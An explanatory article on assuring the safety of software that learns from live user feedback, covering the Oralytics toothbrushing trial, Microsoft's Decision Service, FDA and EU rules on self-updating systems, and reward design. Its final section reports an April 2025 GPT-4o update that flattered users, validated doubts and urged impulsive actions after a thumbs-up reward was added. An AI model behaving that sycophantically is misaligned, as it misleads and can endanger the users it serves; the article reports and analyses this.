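# Safety assurance for systems that learn from live user feedback

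## How systems learn from live users, and why this complicates safety assurance

Some deployed software chooses an action for each user, records how the user responds, and uses the response to adjust its later choices. News sites choose headlines this way, and health apps choose when to send a reminder. The system's *policy* is the rule that maps its information about a user to an action, or to a probability for each action. *Live user feedback* is any response from real users that changes the policy, such as a click, a rating, a sensor reading, or a driver taking over the wheel. *Safety assurance* means establishing, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of this work assumes that a product stays the same between releases, but these systems change their own policies while people rely on them.

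### One decision in a toothbrushing app

Oralytics is a phone app for people at risk of dental disease. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the app that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors, installed the app and stayed in the trial for 70 days. Twice a day, before the participant's usual morning and evening brushing, the app either sent a prompt or did not, for a total of 140 decisions per person.

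On a given evening, the software first gathers information about the participant's situation. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) lists the inputs: time of day, recent brushing, the number of recent prompts, and recent use of the app. A linear regression uses these inputs to predict the result with and without a prompt. The software converts the difference between the two predictions, and the uncertainty in that difference, into a probability of sending a prompt, then uses a random draw with that probability to decide whether to send one.

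Suppose the draw comes out as "send". The software stores the situation and the action. Later the toothbrush supplies the response, which the software turns into a number called the *reward*. A scheduled job then adds the reward to the stored decision. On Sunday mornings the software re-estimates its model from every decision so far, and it uses the new estimates to choose everyone's prompts for the following week.

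Trella and colleagues used one model for all participants because 140 decisions are too few to learn much about any one person, even though they thought participants were likely to differ. As a result, one participant's brushing in March can change the prompts another participant gets in April.

### Bandits and full reinforcement learning

The Oralytics algorithm is a version of a *contextual bandit*, a method that learns which action suits which situation and treats each decision as separate from the next. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines can find out which pays best only by playing them. *Reinforcement learning* is the broader term for learning a policy from rewards. In its full form, the system's actions also affect the situations it meets later.

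In an August 2017 Microsoft Research article, Agarwal and Langford use the game of Go to explain the difference. A player makes many moves before the winner is known, and the result then gives little information about which moves deserve the credit. This credit-assignment problem does not arise in a contextual bandit, where each reward is assumed to contain all the relevant feedback about a single action, and the action is assumed not to affect what comes next.

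That assumption does little harm when a news site shows articles to different visitors, but it matters more when the same person keeps coming back. A toothbrushing reminder may work tonight but make the person quicker to swipe away tomorrow's, and a dose of a drug may still be in the body when the next one is due. A plain bandit counts tonight's brushing as the reminder's reward but leaves out the fatigue the reminder causes.

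As a compromise, Trella and colleagues kept the bandit but added to its reward a tuned approximation of a prompt's effect on later situations. An earlier paper on the app, *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022), gives practical reasons for staying with bandits. They run reliably and stably online, and a trial team cannot easily change the algorithm once the study has begun. The compromise seems sensible, but protection against slow effects such as fatigue then depends on how good the approximation is.

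### Partial feedback and exploration

After the system sends a prompt, the toothbrush records how the participant brushed, but not how they would have brushed without the prompt. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, call this *partial feedback*. They contrast it with ordinary supervised learning, where the true label of a photograph ("dog") is enough to grade every possible guess, whereas the participant's response can be used to grade only the action the system took.

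Even a good prediction model may not make up for missing data on untried actions. *Exploration for Evaluation and Optimization* (Langford, 2017) gives a small example with two situations, two actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. The existing policy takes action 1 in the first situation and earns 0.8, and takes action 2 in the second and earns 0.2. The model has no data on the other two combinations and predicts 0.5 for both. Because 0.5 is higher than 0.2, the system switches to action 1 in the second situation, where it earns 0.3. Because 0.5 is lower than 0.8, it keeps taking action 1 in the first situation, although action 2 would earn 1.0. Refitting the model on the new data raises its estimate for that untried action only from 0.5 to 0.514, still far too low to prompt a trial, and the system can go on like this indefinitely. If the situations were types of patient and the actions were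 treatments (clinical decisions are one of Langford's examples), the first group would never get the better treatment.

The solution is *exploration*, choosing actions partly at random to learn their effects. Oralytics needed it because the developers' existing data showed how people brush, but not how messages affect their brushing. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes these data, which came from 32 users of an earlier version over 28 days, none of whom received any messages. The developers could learn the effect of messages only by sending them to some people at some times and withholding them at others.

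Two common ways to explore are *epsilon-greedy* and *Thompson sampling*. Epsilon-greedy usually takes the action that currently looks best, but in a fixed share of decisions (epsilon) it picks at random from all the actions. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. In its standard form, it draws one plausible value for the benefit of an action from the range the evidence allows, and acts as though that value were true.

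As an invented example of how they differ, suppose the model estimates that a prompt this evening would add 5 seconds of good brushing, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds.

- Epsilon-greedy with epsilon at 20% sends the prompt in 90% of such cases: the 80% in which it follows the estimate, plus half of the random 20%.
- Thompson sampling sends it in about 69% of cases, because 69% of the plausible values lie above zero.

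If more data shrinks the standard deviation to 2.5 seconds while the estimate stays at 5, Thompson sampling raises the probability of sending a prompt to about 98%, so it experiments less as the evidence gets stronger. Epsilon-greedy stays at 90% until somebody lowers epsilon, so it keeps withholding one prompt in ten from people who would probably benefit. However, an auditor can read epsilon-greedy's rate of experimentation directly from its settings. Oralytics uses Thompson sampling but replaces the sharp cutoff at zero with a smooth curve, partly to make the algorithm's behaviour easier to replicate.

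### Multiworld testing

Random choices also help developers evaluate new policies. If the system records the probability with which it chose each action at the moment of choice (the *logged probability*), an analyst can later correct for the fact that it tried some actions more often than others, and estimate how a quite different policy would have done. *Multiworld testing* uses one set of randomised, logged decisions to evaluate many policies at once. The usual alternative is the A/B test, which sends a share of users to policy A and a share to policy B, so every new candidate needs its own live users. Agarwal and Langford say that with multiworld testing, nobody has to run the alternative policy or even know in advance what it is. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a billion policies can be evaluated with the data needed for 21 A/B tests. This is useful for safety because a developer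 can reject a bad policy before any users are exposed to it.

The term comes from a Microsoft Research project that began in November 2013, had its first internal release in June 2015 and was announced publicly in July 2016, according to the lab's *Multiworld Testing*. The resulting software, the Decision Service, ran the whole loop of exploring, logging, learning and deploying. *The Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, the post that introduced it to outside users, argues that systems which ignore the bias their own decisions introduce "fail near-universally", often because they become good at predicting clicks on what they already show.

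The Decision Service's showcase was the MSN news site, which made it the default for logged-in users in early 2016. Agarwal and Langford report that clicks on MSN.com rose 26%. In the technical paper, Agarwal and colleagues report a gain of more than 25% over the editors' ordering in one segment of the homepage during a two-week test, and 5.3% in another segment that received ten times the traffic. The 26% appears to come from the smaller segment. If both segments had similar initial click rates, the combined gain would be nearer 7%. That would still be a real improvement on a strong baseline, but it is a gain in clicks, measured by the developers themselves.

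Microsoft opened a simpler version, the Custom Decision Service, for public preview in May 2017 and later sold the same kind of loop as Azure Personalizer. A customer's application sent Personalizer a list of items, showed the user the item Personalizer chose, and sent back a score between 0 and 1. Microsoft's *Updates Archives* (2023) and *Ending Support in 2026* both say the service would end on 1 October 2026. Microsoft had accepted no new customers since 20 September 2023. The retirement date has now passed, but there is still no confirmation that the service shut down, and Microsoft's product page has advertised it without a retirement notice. The core algorithms are still available in Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source library.

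### What learning does to a safety case

Safety assurance usually relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the case shows that a policy is safe for adults with sound teeth and a working phone, it covers nobody else. For a *locked system*, whose policy changes only when the developer releases a new version, the evidence applies to the product in use because users get the same version that engineers tested.

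A learning system's policy keeps changing while people use it. An Oralytics participant who stays for 70 days meets about ten successive policies, and MSN's servers received a new model every five minutes, or 288 a day. Testing one policy gives no direct evidence about the next, and no team can review 288 a day by hand. The safety argument therefore has to rest on what stays fixed, namely the update procedure and the limits within which every policy it produces must stay. The Oralytics team faced a version of this problem for other reasons. Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must be registered in advance, so the team registered an algorithm and tried to minimise ad hoc changes to it, while the policy changed every week as the protocol intended. It is less clear whether a fixed algorithm is enough to support a safety argument, because its behaviour depends on data that nobody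 has seen yet.

Assurance is also harder because the system influences the data it learns from. If it estimates that prompts do not help a group, it sends that group fewer prompts and collects less of the evidence that could correct the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues describe a related effect of timing: "clickbait" articles get clicks quickly, which can temporarily bias a system towards them. A shared model adds to the problem because the average reward can rise while a minority does worse. Microsoft's *Use cases for Personalizer* asks customers to consider what happens when the majority's behaviour determines which items the service never suggests. An assessor can learn little from a healthy average in the system's own log about people for whom the log has little data.

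Exploration also complicates safety assurance, which tends to trace harm to a fault. A system that explores will sometimes take an action it currently rates as worse, even when it is working as designed. MSN ran epsilon-greedy with epsilon at 33%, so it chose at random about a third of the time. That is easy to defend when editors have already vetted every article on the list, but it would be much harder to defend for insulin doses. Microsoft advises customers to consider where exploration might cause harm, and to think carefully before personalising choices that are consequential or irreversible.

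Cutting exploration to almost nothing doesn't solve the problem, because evidence that an action is safe also comes from taking it. Oralytics made at most about 11,000 decisions (79 people, 140 each). If a trial of that size tried a doubtful action in a tenth of its decisions, it would take that action roughly 1,100 times. If each use carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm, there would be about a one-in-three chance that no such harm occurred during the trial. Exploration on this scale can show whether an action tends to work, but it provides only weak evidence that the action is safe.

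Finally, harm may arrive after the reward has been recorded. A system cannot wait indefinitely for feedback. MSN waited ten minutes for a click before it passed a decision on for learning, and Oralytics scored brushing, although the disease it is meant to prevent develops over years. Later harm does not count against the action unless somebody measures it separately and feeds it back. The MSN team checked and found that sessions per user and session length held steady or improved, which is some reassurance that readers were not clicking more and enjoying it less. Few harms are so easy to check. Microsoft advised customers not to use Personalizer to rank specific loan and insurance offers, partly because it takes years, and information "beyond the click", to judge whether such a recommendation was good. A system ranking those offers would keep learning from clicks in the meantime.

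## Deciding how far a deployed system may change itself

Before testing starts, a developer must decide which parts of the system may change after launch, how often, and whether a person approves each change. Those choices determine how much of the safety evidence still applies a month later. Most systems fit one of four arrangements, and regulators are much more comfortable with the first two than with the last.

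### Four update arrangements

The main advantage of a locked system is that its test results stay valid between releases, unless the users or their surroundings change. For example, a reminder policy tested on retired people may work badly once younger shift workers start using the app. The system changes only when the developer ships an update, so nobody has to stop bad updates between releases. The drawback is that any flaw in the original policy remains until somebody notices it and releases a correction.

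In the second arrangement, the developer collects feedback from live users, retrains the policy offline, and releases the result after a review. The system improves with use, and a named person can refuse a bad version before it reaches users. Test results for the old policy do not carry over to the new one, although evidence about the sensors and the release process usually does. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* notes that a developer can update only as often as it can provide assurance for each update. If a proper review takes three weeks, there is little point in retraining every week.

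The third arrangement lets software update the policy on a schedule, within limits that people set beforehand. The Oralytics toothbrushing app worked roughly like this, updating its estimates every Sunday. The system can adapt without waiting for a review, but test results for any one policy no longer apply after the next update. Evidence about the limits stays valid for longer. If the software can never send more than two prompts a day, and a study shows that two prompts a day do no harm whatever their timing, the result applies to every later policy too.

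When a system updates on a schedule, the first chance to stop a bad policy is usually an automatic acceptance test, which compares the new policy with criteria fixed in advance. A person on call can freeze the system afterwards. Without such a test, a service that updates weekly and makes 10,000 decisions a day could make 70,000 decisions under a bad policy before the next update. The test will make mistakes. If it wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable policies and checks ten of them in a year, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent.

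In the fourth arrangement, the policy changes after every interaction. This is the fastest way to adapt, which helps when conditions shift within hours. However, the same service would go through 10,000 policies a day, so only evidence about the learning procedure and its limits would stay valid. Harm may also build up over thousands of tiny updates, with no single bad one to stop. Only automatic limits can act before the next user is affected. A person can halt the learning and restore a saved policy, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

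For most services where a bad choice can hurt someone, the fourth arrangement seems to offer little over the third. For example, people's responses to medication reminders probably do not change fast enough for waiting until Sunday to matter much.

A developer also has to decide whether every user gets the same update. A system that adapts separately to each of 500 clinics every week produces 26,000 policies a year. Each clinic's policy is based on less data than a shared one would be.

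### Change control plans for US medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Doing this for weekly updates would be impractical. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows the agency to authorise planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to market the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

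The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. The December 2024 version describes the three parts of a plan in detail:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should have. It states whether software or people will make the change, whether all devices will get the same one, and how often updates will happen. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
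- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It includes the acceptance criteria for each change.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias. It also covers how one change affects another, and the cumulative effect of making them all.

The protocol must also cover failure. If a change misses its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, it records the failure and does not make the change. The manufacturer may test again if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. The FDA also asks whether there will be criteria for rolling back an update and how the manufacturer will detect performance changes in patient subgroups.

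The protocol requires the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original, which is especially useful for a system that updates often. Suppose a reminder system starts with 90% of doses taken on time, and the acceptance test allows each new policy to be up to one percentage point worse than the last. Ten updates could each pass and together lower the figure to 80%. If the same margin also applied to the original version, the second one-point drop would fail the test.

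In the 2024 text, the FDA says it "will consider" plans that include automatic updates, and it lists continuous learning among the update frequencies a plan may describe. It adds that devices that update automatically are more complex, suggests that manufacturers set guardrails on the range of automatic updates, and recommends discussing the plan with the agency before applying. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a law firm's summary of the August 2025 version, indicates that manufacturers must still state whether updates are automatic and how often they will occur.

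"Will consider" falls short of a promise to authorise. All four arrangements are open in principle, but the testing requirements fit the first three much better. A manufacturer can run an acceptance test before a weekly update, using test data kept apart from the training data, but it can hardly do so between one user's response and the next user's prompt. It could instead define the whole permitted range of policies as the planned change and show in advance that every policy in it is acceptable. That seems feasible when the system chooses among a few harmless messages, but much less so when it sets a dose.

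Labelling is also difficult because the FDA wants users to have information about the version they are using, including its current performance. If the policy changes after every interaction, the manufacturer would first have to define what counts as a version.

The guidance's worked examples are hypothetical. In those about an intensive-care alarm, a ventilator adviser and an ultrasound assistant, the manufacturer retrains the model and tests it before release. The guidance does not show that the FDA has authorised a device that learns continuously from its users, so a developer who wants to build one should not assume that a precedent exists.

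A plan is also binding once the FDA has authorised it. Significant changes outside the plan, or changes made by a different method from the one in the protocol, will probably need a new application. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device can be legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it. Changing the plan itself will generally need a new application too, so a developer can't get a narrow range of updates authorised and then widen it on its own.

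These rules may change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which acknowledges that they may keep adjusting after deployment. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft guidance nor policy. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

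### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act addresses learning after release directly, but only for systems it classes as *high-risk*. These include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as selecting job applicants, and AI in some products that other EU safety laws regulate. Before placing a high-risk system on the market, the provider (usually the developer) must put it through a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements.

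If a high-risk system continues to learn after deployment, Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires its provider to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. The provider must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The provision seems to cover a reminder system that sends one group fewer reminders and so learns less about that group. To satisfy an assessor, the provider could show that the system keeps collecting enough evidence about each group.

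Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification to a high-risk system triggers a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn, however, a change does not count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, one of the explanatory notes that help courts interpret the Act, describes these changes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

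It is unclear how precisely a provider must determine a change in advance. The recital's wording better fits a broad reading, in which the provider fixes the learning procedure, the limits and the expected range of performance. A strict reading would require the provider to know the new policy itself, which is impossible for a system that learns from future users. The FDA's three-part plan would be a sensible model for the provider's documentation, although following it would not guarantee compliance with EU law.

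The provider still has duties after advance approval. Another recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, presents monitoring after release as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn, and calls for providers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

A change of purpose can matter even when the algorithm stays the same. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that a system designed for a use that is not high-risk can move into the high-risk class when somebody repurposes it. A scheduling tool, for example, could become high-risk if a hospital began using it to decide which patients to treat first.

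The EU postponed these duties in 2026. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and the later one to AI in products under existing safety laws. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the second group includes medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the amendments on the original text, so readers can easily check the current wording there.

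### Medical devices in the United Kingdom

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has endorsed the idea of a change control plan, and in October 2023 it published guiding principles for these plans jointly with the FDA and Health Canada. Under these principles, a plan should be focused, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life. The principles do not authorise any particular update, so a manufacturer cannot rely on them as it could on an authorised plan in the United States.

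Regulators are also trying to align their approaches. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports new guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which aims to harmonise predetermined change control plans for software across countries. US and UK officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026). For now, a developer with a plan authorised in the US should ask the UK regulator, the MHRA, how it will treat the same updates, rather than assume that the authorisation carries over.

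### Aircraft and road vehicles

The FAA divides AI into *learning* systems, which change during operation, and *learned* systems, which do not, even if machine learning produced them. The newest aircraft collision-avoidance standard, ACAS X, uses risk models that engineers developed this way. A manufacturer may record flight data, retrain offline and release an update, but each new version must go through safety assurance.

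Learning AI keeps changing in operation. In its AI safety roadmap, the FAA accepts that nobody can qualify every version of such a system, so the safety argument has to address the learning itself. The agency considers this a research topic, because a system may learn something false, or something that holds only in unusual conditions, and become less safe than it was at approval. Possible answers include active monitoring and recurrent certification, and the agency thinks new regulations may be necessary. The roadmap proposes no method for approving a learning system today.

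The FAA has trouble even with learned AI, meaning models that are frozen and no longer learning. Engineers normally trace each low-level software requirement to a higher-level one, but they cannot do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. The agency therefore wants to gain experience in lower-risk uses first, such as small drones and functions whose failure would have only minor effects. Its reluctance to approve models that keep learning is understandable, given how much work remains on frozen ones.

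The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar position. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, and leaves out learning in operation. Under both agencies' approaches, developers who want to improve a system with flight data should plan for the second arrangement.

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates for road vehicles in the countries that apply it, which include EU members, the UK and Japan but not the United States. A manufacturer needs an approved system for managing updates. Before each update, it must assess whether the new software affects the vehicle's compliance with the rules under which the vehicle was approved. If so, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. For updates sent over the air, it must also ensure that a failed installation leaves the vehicle with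 its previous software or in a safe state.

These rules suit a manufacturer that collects driving data from its fleet, retrains centrally and sends every car an identifiable new version. They are harder to apply to a driving policy that changes inside each car, because there is no separate package to assess before installation. Two cars that left the factory with the same software could also behave differently a month later. UN working groups have been preparing a broader regulation on automated driving systems, so a developer should check its current text as well as Regulation 156.

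### Which changes to a medication reminder could be authorised in advance?

A hypothetical app reminds adults to take their tablets for high blood pressure. A pharmacist sets a two-hour window for each dose, and the app chooses when to send a reminder within that window and which of twelve approved messages to use. A sensor in the pill bottle records whether the person opened it in time. Every Sunday, the software updates its policy for choosing reminder times and messages.

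A simple reminder app may not need FDA authorisation. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) describes January 2026 guidance that clarified when wellness products and decision-support software fall outside device regulation. The decision-support exclusion would not apply to this app, because it covers recommendations to health professionals and the app addresses patients. Suppose the app is a regulated device and the manufacturer wants a plan for its Sunday updates.

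The description of modifications would say that software refits the model every week, for all users at once, with the same inputs and the same twelve messages. The protocol would specify which data the manufacturer sets aside for testing. It might require that the rate of on-time doses fall no more than one percentage point below the original version's, both overall and among people over 75, and that the old policy stay in place if an update fails. The impact assessment would have to cover both missed and double doses, since someone who took a tablet early might take another when a late reminder arrives. A bottle sensor cannot count tablets, so the manufacturer would need some other way to detect double doses.

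The FDA has not ruled on this app, but its recommendations and hypothetical cases give a fair idea of how it might treat other changes.

| Proposed change | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Support another brand of pill bottle | Plan | The FDA allows new sources of the same signal if they meet specifications set in advance. |
| Add age as an input | Plan, if named there | The FDA gives age as an example of a limited new input. |
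| Adjust the timing separately for each clinic | Plan, if it states which local conditions justify a difference | The FDA's ventilator case allows changes specific to a site. |
| Measure success by a tap on "taken" instead of the bottle sensor | New review, unless the protocol provides for it | In the ventilator case, a manufacturer that had to change its reference standard needed a new application. |
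| Offer the app to children | New review | The plan has to stay within the intended use, and children are outside it. |
| Warn doctors that a patient is about to miss doses | New review | In the intensive-care case, a new claim to predict instability before it began needed a new application. |
| Tell patients whether to take or skip a late dose | New review | This is treatment advice, with risks that the reminder's evidence does not cover. |

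After the change in how the app measures success, the policy might learn to produce taps while fewer people took their tablets, because people can tap "taken" without opening the bottle. The change could easily be treated as a minor technical fix, since the messages, the users and the weekly job would stay the same. A developer should therefore put the definition of the reward under the same change control as the model.

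## Choosing the feedback signal and guarding it against error and abuse

If the reward leaves out a harm, the policy can drift towards causing it even when every update runs as planned. People can also give the system inaccurate feedback, by mistake or on purpose. Developers therefore have to choose what to measure, decide how to handle responses that arrive late or never, and limit how far any one user can move the policy.

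### From the outcome to a number

The outcome that matters often develops too slowly to learn from, as dental disease did in the 70-day Oralytics trial. A developer can instead use an earlier cause of that outcome as the signal, if the system can influence it, a sensor can record it within hours, and its link to the outcome is well supported. Dentists recommend brushing for two minutes twice a day, so the Oralytics team measured brushing.

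The developer should then ask how a policy could raise the reward without improving anyone's health. If the reward were the seconds spent brushing, a policy could raise it by getting people to brush for ten minutes, or to scrub so hard that they hurt their gums. It could also send so many prompts that people brush more this week and mute the app the next. The Oralytics reward has a term for each of these problems.

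### The Oralytics trial and its reward

After a pilot with 10 people in spring 2023, the main trial enrolled about five new participants every two weeks. The algorithm decided only whether to send a prompt. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, explain that a different part of the software picked the text at random from three categories. The first announced a gift for the participant, the second announced a gift for the participant's favourite charity, and the third was a question and answer in the morning or feedback on earlier brushing in the evening. The algorithm could therefore learn when a prompt helps, but not which kind helps most.

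Two of the algorithm's inputs, which the reward also uses, are weighted averages over the previous 14 decisions. One is the average brushing quality, and the other is the share of decisions that led to a prompt. More recent decisions get more weight, from about 4% for the oldest to about 11% for the latest.

The reward starts from brushing quality, in seconds:

brushing quality = the smaller of 180 and (brushing time − time spent pressing too hard)

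The cap of 180 means that the system gains nothing by getting people to brush for longer than three minutes. The software then subtracts a cost for burdening the participant:

reward = brushing quality − cost of the prompt

The cost is zero if the system sends nothing. If it sends a prompt, two charges can apply, and they add up:

- The first applies if the participant has been brushing well (a recent average above 111 seconds) and has received prompts at more than half of recent decisions.
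- The second applies if the participant has received prompts at more than 80% of recent decisions, however well they brush.

The 111-second threshold is the median brushing time in an earlier dataset. In 2022 the team planned to set both charges at 100 seconds and to reconsider them as more data came in. With those planned values, the reward for two invented participants who have both just received a prompt would be:

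| | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| Brushing time | 130 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Time pressing too hard | 15 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Brushing quality | 115 | 140 |
| Recent average quality | 90 | 125 |
| Recent share of decisions with a prompt | 40% | 60% |
| Cost of the prompt | 0 | 100 |
| Reward | 115 | 40 |

Participant B brushed better but produced a much lower reward. The same brushing without a prompt would have produced a reward of 140. Prompting B raises the reward only if it adds more than 100 seconds of good brushing, and someone who averages 125 seconds can gain only 55 before reaching the cap. The reward therefore pushes the system to stop prompting B for a while. If B's recent share of prompts were 85%, both penalties would apply and the reward would fall to −60.

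The algorithm can follow these thresholds only roughly because it fits a linear model, which can't reproduce a penalty that jumps from 0 to 100 when the share of prompts passes one half. Some of the penalty will also apply to people just below the threshold, who may then get fewer prompts than the designers intended.

*Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* describes how the two penalties in the reward were chosen. The team tried a grid of values for them in simulated trials of 72 people, whose responsiveness to prompts fell by a fifth, by half or completely when they received too many. It judged each pair of values by brushing quality alone, both on average and for the person at the 25th percentile. Leaving the penalties out of the evaluation is good practice, because a system can raise its reward just by avoiding them. Having no penalties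 gave the worst result in every comparison.

I'd put limited weight on that result, though.

The simulated participants tired of prompts at exactly the thresholds that trigger the penalties, so the simulations show that the penalties help if people tire as the team expected. Only data from real users can show whether they do. The team also had to assume how much effect prompts have, because nobody in the data behind the simulation had received any.

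### Listing the harms that the reward leaves out

A reward covers only what its designers choose to measure and can measure reliably. The Oralytics team considered scoring how evenly people brushed the four zones of the mouth, but dropped the idea because the data required a Bluetooth connection and a participant standing near the docking station, and were available for only about 82% of pilot sessions. As a result, brushing one side of the mouth for two minutes earns the same reward as brushing all of it for two minutes.

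To find such gaps, a developer can go through the actions one at a time and ask whom each could hurt, including when it works as intended, and how soon the harm would show. For an app like Oralytics, the list might begin like this:

| Possible harm | What the reward captures | A separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Gum damage from hard brushing | Seconds of excess pressure | Dental examinations |
| Neglected parts of the mouth | Nothing | Zone data, where available |
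| Annoyance with prompts | An assumed cost above set thresholds | Muted notifications, dropouts, a short survey |
| A drained battery or full storage | Nothing | Technical logs from the phone |
| Worse results for a minority | Nothing specific, because one model serves everyone | Brushing quality by group |

Assumptions can also hide a harm. The Oralytics team believed that a prompt could only improve the next brushing session or leave it unchanged, and Trella and colleagues built the same belief into the simulator they fitted to the trial data. The belief is plausible, but it means the simulator cannot show a prompt making the next session worse. In the pilot, the estimated effect of prompts was negative in one typical situation. That may well have been noise, since the data came from only nine people. The team started the main trial from an average effect of zero in that situation, so the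 live algorithm could still learn that the effect was positive or negative.

Once the list exists, the developer has to decide which harms belong in the reward. If a harm is only a penalty in the reward, the system can trade it for enough benefit. For example, if a reminder system earned 1 point for each dose taken on time and lost 50 points for each fall, its score would rise if it caused one fall for every 51 extra doses. Such a trade may be acceptable when the harm is mild annoyance. For a harm that nobody should trade against a benefit, a fixed limit outside the reward is much safer.

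### Late and missing responses

A system that learns from each response as it arrives favours actions that get quick responses. Suppose a medication app has two messages. Half the people who get message A take their tablet, all within ten minutes. Of those who get message B, 20% take it within ten minutes and another 50% take it with breakfast over the next two hours. B works better overall, by 70% to 50%, but A leads by 50% to 20% after ten minutes. A system that updates every few minutes could switch most people to A before B's later results arrive.

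The usual remedy is to wait the same fixed time after every decision before counting it, and then to give a default value, often zero, to any decision without a response. With a two-hour wait, the app would compare A and B fairly. The default value is needed too, because if the app waited but ignored decisions without a response, it would count only successes, and both messages would score 100%.

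Waiting makes learning slower. A service that makes 10,000 decisions a day has about 830 awaiting an outcome at any moment if the wait is two hours, and 70,000 if it is a week. The wait also has to be long enough for harms to appear as well as benefits. If a tablet lowers blood pressure within hours but causes dizziness that leads to falls over several weeks, a developer who waits one day will record the benefit and miss the falls. No single waiting time suits both, so the falls need a separate measure.

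The default value can mislead even when the waiting time is right, because a missing response can mean that the person did nothing or that the equipment failed to record what they did. In the Oralytics trial, brushing quality was zero at about 48% of decisions. The toothbrush sent its data through a dock, so an undocked brush could look much like an unused one unless the software distinguished them.

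If failures are equally common after every action, false zeros mostly make the system learn more slowly. Suppose 90% of people take their tablet with a reminder and 80% without, and the sensor loses a fifth of all records. If each lost record is counted as zero, the measured rates become 72% and 64%. The reminder still looks better, but its apparent benefit falls from ten percentage points to eight.

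The problem is worse if the action affects whether the data arrive. Suppose 80% of people take their tablet with or without a reminder, but a reminder leads people to open the app, which uploads the sensor's records. If 95% of records arrive after a reminder and 75% arrive without one, and missing records count as missed doses, the measured rate is 76% with a reminder and 60% without. Reminders will appear highly effective, so the system will send more of them.

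Oralytics instead stored decisions affected by failed or malformed data but kept them out of the policy update, so a technical fault was not counted as a zero. If data go missing more often for people who are doing badly, however, leaving those decisions out overstates how well people are doing. A developer can record "observed no response" and "could not observe" as separate outcomes, and compare the share of lost records across actions and groups. It can also calculate the range of possible results by assuming that none, then all, of the missing records would have shown the desired response. If a quarter of the records are missing and 80% of the rest show a tablet taken, the true figure lies between 60% and 85%. When the choice of action depends on where in that range the true figure lies, the data are too incomplete to support an update.

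### When users' approval becomes the reward

Ratings are attractive as a reward because they are cheap, quick to collect and available for almost any product, but people often approve of things that do them no good. In language models, the best-known result is *sycophancy*, the tendency to please or agree with users even when this makes answers less honest or useful.

The clearest case from a large product is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

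OpenAI trains such a model with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

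An invented example shows how a change of weights alone can have this effect. A user says they plan to stop taking their medicine. The main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user ratings give them 4 and 9. If ratings make up 10% of the total score, the frank answer wins by 7.6 to 5.4. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6. The flattering answer wins whenever the weight on ratings is above 37.5%.

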